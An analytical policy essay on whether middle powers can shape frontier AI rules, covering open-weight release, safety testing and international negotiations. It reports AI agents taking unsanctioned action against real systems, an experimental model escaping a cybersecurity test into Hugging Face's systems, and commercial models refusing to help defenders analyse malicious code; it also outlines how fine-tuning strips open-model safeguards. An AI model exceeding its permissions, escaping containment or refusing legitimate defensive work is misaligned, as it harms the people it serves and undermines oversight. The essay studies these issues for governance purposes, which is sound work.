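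India practises "normative intermediation", which means changing the terms in which other countries discuss a problem. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, where India moved the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion. Tran says similar language appeared in later negotiations.

These cases don't show that vouching for AI systems gives a state influence over frontier developers. South Korea got its waivers because of its factories, and would probably have got them even if AI models were perfectly easy to explain. India influenced the wording of agreements without certifying anything. Only Singapore's case is mainly about testing and trust, and the evidence there is that companies and neighbouring countries use its methods. In none of the cases did the United States or China accept a third country's certificate for the other's AI.

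Tran also chose three apparent successes. It is hard to know how much the methods mattered without a similar country that tried them and failed. Tran calls the paper an initial exploration, does not offer a full causal theory, and acknowledges that it leaves out Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates and says too little about the EU.

The distrust that creates a need for a go-between also makes the job difficult, because Washington would have to let Singaporean inspectors examine systems that it guards from China. Inspectors could check some promises without understanding a model's inner workings. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, for example, inspectors would mainly need to check chips and data centres.

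Testing has a clearer effect when a law or a large customer demands it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the code requires companies to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Middle powers could train those evaluators and help decide what a good test is. Some middle powers already know how to test advanced systems. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues.

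Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in that study have an AI safety institute or something similar, but none of the institutes it names has enforcement powers, so they can tell a developer that its model is dangerous but cannot stop its release. Building an institute costs far less than building a frontier model, though it still needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Where access is voluntary, developers may also stop granting it to an institute that publishes embarrassing results. British testing skill would therefore have more influence if the EU, or a large group of buyers, refused models that failed the tests.

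### What open models could add

An open model could help a state that controls a chokepoint withstand retaliation, though it wouldn't create the chokepoint. If the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports and Washington cut off American AI services in response, Dutch hospitals and ministries with a working open model would face less disruption. The Netherlands would still need American security guarantees, and ASML would still need light sources from San Diego.

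Open models have a mixed effect on market power. European regulators could enforce a costly rule with more confidence if companies had a good open model to turn to when an American developer left. But a good open model also makes Europe a less valuable market for the developer, as in the bargaining example. If the developer's yearly profit in Europe fell from 100 to 25, it would leave rather than pay 30 to filter its training data.

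Open models make it easier for government buyers to change suppliers. Sim and colleagues note that some software already lets customers switch between models through a single interface. A government with its own benchmark can also check whether a cheaper model does the job before signing a contract. Sharing the benchmark with other governments would give it more weight, as with the cancer scans.

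Open models are probably most useful for training evaluators. A student in Nairobi or Seoul can study an open-weight model's inner workings, remove its safeguards to see what it could do if misused, and publish a test that others can repeat, whereas an outside tester of a closed model usually sees only its answers. But evaluators do not need a model from a middle power for this. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be better practice than Mistral Large 4 because it is closer to the systems they will eventually have to test.

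Evaluators can find out what was in the training data of a fully open model such as the Swiss Apertus, so they can check whether a method for detecting what a model has learned gives the right answer. They could then use the method on closed models with more confidence.

Singapore already runs AI Verify, a programme for testing AI systems, and its SEA-LION project has adapted Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama to Southeast Asian languages. Sim and colleagues write that AI Verify has made it easier for firms to use AI in finance, logistics and public services, and that SEA-LION has shown that Singapore can train and adapt models. Those are good reasons to support both projects, but neither has yet given Singapore a say in how Alibaba or Meta trains its models.

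## Whether open release is compatible with binding rules

The fourth premise of the argument is that releasing models openly does not defeat the rules middle powers hope to win. This is true of some rules, such as requiring developers to test a model before release or limiting the computing power used to train it, which work whether or not the developer later publishes the weights. But many proposals for dangerous models also expect the developer to monitor how people use a model, correct its faults and withdraw it if necessary, which no developer can do with copies on other people's machines.

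### What a developer loses on release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer cannot do with a downloaded copy of a model, such as monitor its use, cut off accounts, update safeguards or shut it down. If Anthropic's Fable 5 had been open-weight, the US order in June would not have affected copies people already had, and Anthropic's new filter would have worked only for users who chose to install it.

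Some safeguards come with a model's weights, including its training to refuse dangerous requests. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that users can remove such safeguards much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Even harmless data can weaken this training, so a labour ministry could accidentally damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on information about benefits.

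Most people could not remove a model's safeguards themselves, but a skilled team can do it once and publish the altered model for everyone. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete that version, and the *International AI Safety Report* considers such deletion a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive this treatment. One method, unlearning, is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated the best versions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tamper-resistant training among the field's unsolved problems.

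Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM open-weight models. In an earlier framework, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab proposed managing medium-risk models by checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people used the models. In the new framework, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures depend on control that developers give up when they release a model's weights.

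### Rules that still work

| Rule | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Work | Work equally well |
| Tests before release | Work | Work, but must cover altered versions |
| Duties on organisations that use the model | Work | Work |
| Monitoring of users | The developer can do it | Only hosts can do it, for their own customers |
| Correction of faults | The developer updates everyone's model | Each user decides whether to update |
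| Withdrawal | The developer turns the model off | Hosts can delete it, but private copies remain |

A limit on training applies before any weights exist. Inspectors could check compliance with a cap on computing power, such as the one the Indian strategist Sundeep Waslekar has proposed, whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights. Published weights would help inspectors a little by revealing the model's size, though not the amount of training text.

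Duties before release matter more for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. Open-weight models also need different tests. Testers can examine a closed model as customers will use it, filters included, but with an open-weight model they also have to train it to do harm and measure what it can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

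The US government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this makes no sense. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to a closed model. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the new version from the tests a closed one would need just because Meta planned to release its weights.

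MacCarthy would ban models that fail their tests and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. This could work fairly well for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, which requires 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it, and a cloud company could refuse them. A foreign intelligence service would not need to rent. The ban would also weaken as developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models.

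Writers on both sides of the export control debate think these intermediaries matter. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still help after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that miss their aims, but also looks to the firms that provide access to models. But American law cannot easily reach a cloud company in another country, so MacCarthy wants Washington to work with Beijing.

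Rules for organisations that use AI are the most compatible with open release. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to see first can follow the same rules whether the model is open or closed. But such rules do little to stop people who already intend to break the law. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone alters an open-weight model to do harm.

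### The case against openness

The main argument against openness is that it helps people misuse AI. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

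K3 was therefore well behind the frontier but could still help an attacker. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, but ordinary customers cannot switch them off.

Developers often defend a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools. If a free model with the same abilities is already available, releasing another adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report* considers this approach reasonable but warns that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk of a serious attack by 10 per cent, each increase might look acceptable, but the risk after the tenth would be 2.6 times what it was at the start.

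Accidents can spread too. If thousands of services use the same open-weight model, they all inherit its faults, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. With horizontal lock-in, the applications that are hard to move to another supplier may also be slow to update.

Few of these critics want to close every model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes keeping only the most capable tier closed and leaving the lower tiers open, so that people could still run models privately, audit them and adapt them to languages that companies neglect.

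### The case for openness

In July, American officials were considering sanctions and legal liability for companies that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, according to Lawfare. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It adds that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

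Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the people who run them. But an incident this summer supports the signatories' point about defence. An experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to analyse the malicious code, but they refused to examine some of it, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. Hall uses the incident in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* to illustrate the limits of safeguards that developers control. Attackers and defenders can download the same model, so one incident cannot show which side gains more overall.

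Like Surman, the signatories argue that outside scrutiny makes models safer. A developer could get some of that scrutiny by giving the weights only to auditors, but public release has the advantage that the developer doesn't choose who examines them.

Supporters also worry about concentrated power. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep similar models from malicious people elsewhere, and questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, said at the India AI Impact Summit in February that the open-source movement had been about shifting power and holding people to account, and that publishing weights alone falls short of this (Digital Watch, *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*, 2026). Smith and colleagues,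 who wrote about the meanings of openness, add that big companies can use partial openness to entrench themselves while profiting from other people's unpaid improvements.

Poorer countries have the most practical reason to want open models. Just Security expects that most governments and universities will never be able to afford a frontier model of their own, so will build on open ones. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, was more cautious on the same panel as Nelson, warning that a push for adoption can turn poorer countries into testing grounds for foreign models and draw attention away from problems in health and education.

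Keeping only the top tier of models closed would address the concern about access fairly well. A clinic that needs to translate medical notes loses little if it cannot download the world's most capable model. But this compromise would not address the concern about power, which is mainly about the top tier, because a few companies, most of them American, would still control those models. Someone who worries most about misuse can accept it much more easily than someone who worries most about who controls AI.

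### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a safety measure before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general programming. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

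To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version that it had trained without these cuts. Both took the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results along with those of two other models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
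| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent of the tasks and put it below a rival open model instead of above it. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Its score was 47.7 percentage points higher, and without the cuts it would have been 57.2 points higher, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

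This is probably because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and work out why it crashes has learned much of what it needs to attack the program. Filtering training data should work better where the danger lies in a narrow body of specialised facts. The *International AI Safety Report* says that removing harmful training data can protect a model against malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than safeguards added later. But Tse and colleagues note that a user can still give the model the missing information in a document or through a search tool.

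Moonshot's scores also don't show how much it would cost to train the lost skill back into the model. A regulator would have to try it to find out. The cuts also make the model less able to help people find and repair flaws in their own software, which Moonshot itself gives as a benefit of open-weight models.

The example supports the claim that developers can accept limits before release more strongly than the claim that filtering makes a release safe. A binding rule modelled on it should set a maximum score on an independent test and let the developer decide how to meet it. If the rule required only filtering, K3.1 Pro would comply even with a score of 81 per cent.

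### Thresholds, staged release and open tools

One compromise is to allow open release only for models below a certain level of capability. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, records calls to restrict capabilities above certain thresholds and keep smaller models fully open. However, size is a poor guide to capability because developers keep making models of the same size more capable.

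Overall ability can also be a misleading measure of risk, because a model can trail the frontier in most respects and still be close to it in a dangerous one. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on one set of questions about biological risks. A regulator would therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of danger.

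Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. A model's zone depends on what a well-funded team could make it do after further training. The thresholds between zones are lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company that hosts its model can catch some misuse after release. The thresholds also depend on how well a society could withstand an attack, so a given model would become safer to publish if hospitals and power companies improved their defences.

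A government would also have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the frontier. Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier sets a moving threshold, so it can publish a more capable model each time a closed model advances the frontier. A fixed threshold would limit how capable a model anyone could download. But if closed models kept improving, open ones would fall further behind and become a worse fallback for the middle powers that rely on them.

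Staged release gives people time to find problems. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tying wider access to safety criteria that others can test. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests.

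The stages can be very short. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, but had run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had no power to delay the release. A binding rule could set a minimum period between stages and let a regulator extend it. The decision to publish would then be more careful, but still irreversible.

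Another compromise is to open everything around the most capable models except their weights. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) reports that speakers at the summit broadly agreed on the need for shared, open tools for evaluating AI. Some speakers distinguished open tools from open findings. A laboratory can use an open tool to discover a model's flaws and then keep those flaws secret. Some flaws should probably stay secret until the developer has fixed them, but countries that share their other findings can avoid repeating one another's work.

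This kind of openness, such as publishing tests for AI models, conflicts least with binding rules, and middle powers can afford it. A Kenyan test for errors in Swahili medical advice is useful even if nobody in Kenya trains a large model. But a ministry that lost access to a closed model would still need an open model that somebody had judged safe to release.

### Whether a state that relies on open models could support limits on them

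A government that gains influence by publishing models has a reason to oppose limits on publication, so others may doubt its promise to accept them. At the moment, a middle power would give up very little by making such a promise. Mistral's best model is well behind the leading Chinese ones, so France could support a limit set at today's frontier without changing anything. The promise would constrain France once a French model reached the limit, which is also when the French government would be most tempted to raise it.

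China already faces this problem, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models while its draft export controls would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot announced its cuts a week after the draft appeared. So a state that benefits from open release can propose limits on it, at least where it fears that others will use the technology against its own infrastructure. The draft is weaker evidence that China would support shared rules, because Beijing alone would decide what to license.

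Companies in middle powers have also accepted some duties. Mistral and Canada's Cohere both signed the July letter, which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Both also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU. They seem willing to accept duties that leave the decision to publish with them, but signing these documents doesn't show whether they would let a regulator stop a release.

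A government could make its promise more believable by giving up some of its discretion, but it would have to do so before it had a model capable enough for its release to be disputed. If it pays for the chips that train a national model, it can write into the contract that the developer may publish the weights only after an independent institute has approved them. It could also let a foreign institute take part in the tests, so that other countries don't have to rely on its word.

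Even a sincere government may hesitate to act alone. Just Security warns that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, users would move to Chinese models and China's progress would probably not slow. A middle power has a much smaller share of users and even less influence over the outcome, so it could reasonably promise to respect a limit on the condition that the main American and Chinese publishers did too. But if any one of them refused, everyone else would be free to ignore the limit.

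It would be worse for a coalition to seek strict rules for American closed models and an exemption for its own open ones. MacCarthy argues that the United States removes a reason for China to cooperate by leaving open-weight models out of its safety review. The coalition would likewise give other countries less reason to cooperate. Washington could dismiss its proposals as protection for weaker competitors, and Beijing could claim the same exemption for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

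## The obstacles to a worldwide framework

The third premise is that middle powers can use their leverage to secure rules that apply to frontier developers, including those in the United States and China. Most middle powers have no such rules even in their own law. To get the rules adopted worldwide, they would have to win over an American government that rejects global governance of AI and a Chinese government that is unlikely to let outsiders inspect its companies' secrets. They would also have to turn down the separate deals each is offered.

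### What middle powers have enacted

The most detailed evidence on existing rules comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules on general-purpose AI, and outside experts then checked the results. The researchers counted each relevant section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill as one provision. They also recorded where a full search found no rule, to distinguish countries without one from countries nobody had examined.

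They looked at four areas, covering a model from development to use. A government can require an assessment of a model's serious risks, and it can require tests of the model and checks on its developer's claims. It can also prohibit dangerous uses or abilities and watch for breaches, and it can require reports of serious incidents.

The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of them, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had 44 of those 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none.

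Schwab and colleagues describe AI rules as converging in form but diverging in force. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, often in similar terms, but the consequences for a company that ignores the rules vary greatly. The EU, Japan and Kenya all have AI-wide provisions in every area, but the EU can fine a developer that breaks its law, while Japan and Kenya have no binding law on general-purpose AI. Twelve of Britain's 44 provisions are binding, but these are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

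The study identified 136 provisions on testing, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, require developers to evaluate their own models. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but the detailed findings count the Korean one, which applies to a broad group of AI businesses that includes developers. Self-assessment is the most common method, appearing in 90 of the 136 provisions. Within the study's sample, only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents. The sample excludes the United States, where a California law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

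Of the prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test a model for an ability before its release, but can detect a prohibited use only after somebody has tried it. None of the prohibitions sets a level of capability above which it applies. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns hacking. Someone drafting a treaty on those dangers would therefore find very little national law to copy.

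Governments write different rules even when they worry about the same danger, such as AI escaping human control. Under India's guidelines, humans should approve critical actions, while the Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about emergency shutdown and limits on self-copying.

The study records what the texts require, not what companies do, and it leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. It also bases its four areas partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. These limits don't undermine the finding that matters most for the third premise, because any guideline the study missed in Japan or Kenya would not have been binding.

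Tougher laws may come. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would impose mandatory duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July. Brazil's bill had been before its legislature for more than three years, and two Chilean experts expected Chile's bill to go no further in its current form.

### American opposition

The United States hosts most of the companies that a worldwide framework would have to cover, and its government opposes one. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. He argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance must be local because people's needs differ, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries.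 He also complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

President Trump took the same position at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and adding that "we won't allow that to happen". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) gives the word as "robust". A binding worldwide framework would fail on either version. He might still accept strong American rules if he said "globalist", though probably not if he said "robust".

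American companies also ask their government for help against foreign rules. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a count of 260 complaints from ten technology lobby groups to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. The largest share concerned limits on moving data across borders, followed by digital taxes and rules on cloud services. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among the main targets.

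The United States does accept some international commitments, at least when they require little of it. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios spoke just before leaders were due to issue a joint statement. The United States then signed the summit's declaration, as did China, the EU and every other G7 country, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Kratsios also announced a US initiative on standards for AI agents. Middle powers might therefore get further with technical standards than with a treaty.

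Others hope for a friendlier administration. Leicht doubts that one would make much difference, because even Democrats would not be keen on Europeans regulating American AI companies.

### China's position

China sounds much more welcoming than the United States. At the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasts Xi's position with Trump's.

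But China is also building its own institutions, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that China is strengthening these parallel systems while the United States withdraws from international bodies. If each country recruits members for its own organisation, middle powers may end up with two sets of rules, neither of which covers both China and the United States.

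Inspection is a harder problem. The paper argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This objection is weaker for open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose published weights anyone can already inspect. It still applies to how Moonshot trained that model, and to any model that a Chinese company or the army keeps private.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could make AI safer without giving middle powers a say in it. Xi called for coordination between the two great powers, but his appeal came at a bad moment. Business Standard reports that, days earlier, the United States had moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips.

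### What governments can find out and enforce

A regulator cannot write a sensible rule about dangerous abilities without knowing which models have them, and the developers hold most of that information. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that regulators largely depend on what companies report or agree to show them. When Britain announced its AI safety institute in 2023, it promised the institute £100 million over two years. By the paper's estimate, the major private labs spend more than that in a week.

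Voluntary access has nevertheless produced useful results. The UK AI Security Institute has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In April 2026 the institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other countries then asked to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models before release. But Schwab and colleagues report complaints that access is inconsistent and that companies give testers days rather than weeks.

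A legal right to test models would solve part of this problem. An open model would help less, because outsiders can examine it freely but learn little from it about the more capable closed models.

Rivals would also need a way to check each other, which Tran expects to stay difficult because AI systems are opaque. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check than most rules. Schwab and colleagues cite research on hardware and cryptographic methods that could verify how much computing went into training without revealing the weights. Chips might keep secure records that an inspector could add up. If this worked, it would address much of China's objection to inspections, though only for a limit on computing power. Measuring computing power would not reveal whether a smaller model could help build a biological weapon. None of the laws and guidelines in the study requires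 such methods.

Enforcement is even weaker. The EU's AI Office is the only testing body in the study that can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues cite a researcher who warns that even this office has too few resources for its task, so companies may end up deciding how to apply the EU's code.

### The United Nations and the autonomous weapons talks

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In its resolution, the Assembly asked the panel for a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence. The dialogue gives governments a place to discuss AI, but no power over companies or one another.

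So far, neither body has created any duties for developers. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no international institution had made substantial progress on global AI governance. The panel could still be useful, because governments disagree about basic facts and are unlikely to agree on limits until they share some view of the risks. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think the most realistic way forward is to strengthen the weak institutions that already exist.

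Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, suggest how long the next steps might take. Governments discussed these weapons for 13 years before agreeing in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts now have two years to draft a text and that governments have yet to decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

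Governments held their first summit on frontier AI safety in Britain in 2023. At the pace of the weapons negotiators, they would agree to start drafting rules in 2036.

An agreement on frontier AI could take longer than a weapons treaty, since the subject is broader and far more money is at stake. It could also go faster, because accepting a rule about testing commercial models is a smaller concession for a government than giving up a weapon. UN talks usually aim for consensus, which lets a few reluctant governments delay the agreement or weaken the text. A coalition could avoid that by writing rules for its own members first, but those rules would not cover the United States or China.

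### Conflicting interests and private deals

Middle powers do not agree on what they want from AI. Chatham House sets out four strategies for them: specialising in part of the supply chain, siding with one of the two leading countries, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several places. A country that has sided with Washington will be reluctant to back rules that Washington opposes. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many poorer countries care more about getting chips, data and computing power than about writing their own rules.

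These differences appear even among close allies. According to Brookings, France at first opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, but the EU joined in late June. Canada presents itself as a possible leader of the middle powers, but the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives points out that Canada went to the Delhi summit without an AI law. Its last attempt to pass one, Bill C-27, died after years of controversy.

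Britain has the testing expertise to bring other countries together, and Chatham House discussed whether it could do so in an October 2026 article, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* The British government wants to work with other middle powers, but not at the expense of its ties with Washington. In April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that such work should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

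Even countries that want the same rule may not hold out for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten countries ask Washington to require outside tests of every frontier model, and Washington will agree only if at least eight hold out. The tests would be worth 30 to each of the ten, including any that dropped the demand. A country that holds out loses 10 from delayed access to new models, while one that drops the demand gets a private deal worth 15.

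| How many of the other nine hold out | Result for a country that holds out | Result for a country that takes the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | −10 | 15 |
| Seven | 20 | 15 |
| Eight or nine | 20 | 45 |

A country does better by holding out only if exactly seven others do. With fewer, it gives up the deal without getting the tests, and with more, it can take the deal and get the tests anyway. If the countries doubt one another, they will probably all take the deal and get 15 each, instead of the 20 each they would get by holding out together.

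A treaty could help by taking effect only once eight countries had joined, so that no country held out alone. But Washington could break a group of exactly eight by offering one member slightly more than 20. If the group had ten members, Washington would have to win over three of them, but each member would again be tempted to leave the work to the others.

The United States is already making separate offers to other countries. In Delhi, Kratsios announced financing for developing countries that buy American AI, a programme to connect foreign companies with the American AI stack, and technical volunteers under a new branch of the Peace Corps. He hoped that countries' pursuit of sovereign AI would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy". Leicht, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, likewise recommends "very country specific" policies that tie parts of a nation's industry to American AI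 development. This may be good advice for Japan or the Netherlands, but each tie gives a country more to lose by joining others in a demand that the US government dislikes.

Supporters of coalitions have lowered their aims accordingly. "Global consensus on how to govern AI is a no-go," Isabella Wilkinson, who co-wrote the Chatham House paper, said in Delhi. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that she suggested smaller groups start with issues they already agree on, such as how to verify claims about AI, and use international bodies to spread what works. She thought appeals to sovereignty would attract more countries than appeals to shared values.

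*Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) proposes an alliance that would support open models and apply common principles to its members' own companies. The members would then use their combined economic weight to seek wider agreements. Tapscott admits that middle powers "obviously cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop". His plan could improve how members use AI, but it would still have to overcome the temptation of private deals before it could reach American developers.

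### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should give up trying to control frontier development. He is addressing people who work on AI safety, many of whom hope to influence American companies through European law or a UN agreement. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code is an effective way to apply the AI Act, but he expects developers to ask the US government to help them avoid any requirement that becomes a real burden.

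Leicht has even less faith in international agreements. Campaigners for "red lines", or worldwide bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI, have taken their case to the UN, but he doubts that most of the people who matter have heard of it. He thinks no American government will let other countries dictate what it does on AI. He credits the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest that success would require middle powers to threaten critical digital infrastructure, but he considers their plan unworkable because any country that abandoned the coalition would gain so much.

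Leicht also argues that the attempt does harm. It lets American opponents present AI safety as a foreign plan to control their economy, and it asks middle powers to use scarce bargaining power for the whole world's benefit. He would prefer them to prepare for AI built elsewhere, by defending themselves against criminals who use it and by protecting their economies. The second task is especially hard for a middle power because, if American AI replaces its workers, much of the income will go to companies that its government cannot easily tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

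Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have mostly made this change already. The great majority of these countries' rules apply to organisations that buy, use or distribute AI, and Schwab and colleagues see this as a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to govern developers. This fairly answers the charge that these governments are wasting their effort. But it also supports Leicht's view of what they can do, because it confirms that few of their laws apply to developers.

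The two sides differ more over what should come next. Schwab and colleagues want governments to attach legal consequences to the findings of their existing testing bodies, a step that needs no international agreement. A country could, for example, bar hospitals from using a model that had failed a safety test. They also cite an argument that developers will adjust if several large economies ask for the same evidence before buying a system.

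Such a purchasing rule would blur Leicht's distinction between regulating deployment and regulating development. It applies to the buyer, but a developer might have to change how it tests its models to make a sale. Leicht recognises this overlap and counts market rules as regulation of development when companies cannot afford to leave the market. So the disagreement is mostly about how much the buyers matter to the developer, and whether Washington would punish them for imposing the rule.

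Leicht has since proposed a far more ambitious way for middle powers to gain influence. Reed, who interviewed him, reports that he now wants a group of allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what analysts expected five American companies to invest in 2026. If the plan succeeded, these countries could regulate frontier developers of their own. They would still need American and Chinese consent for worldwide rules, but would have more to offer in return.

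### Whether a crisis could break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues also expect little from today's negotiations, but think a serious AI crisis could make cooperation possible. Examples include a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, or people losing control of a powerful system. Governments would then have more to lose from inaction than from agreement, and a few officials might briefly have the authority to overcome the usual objections.

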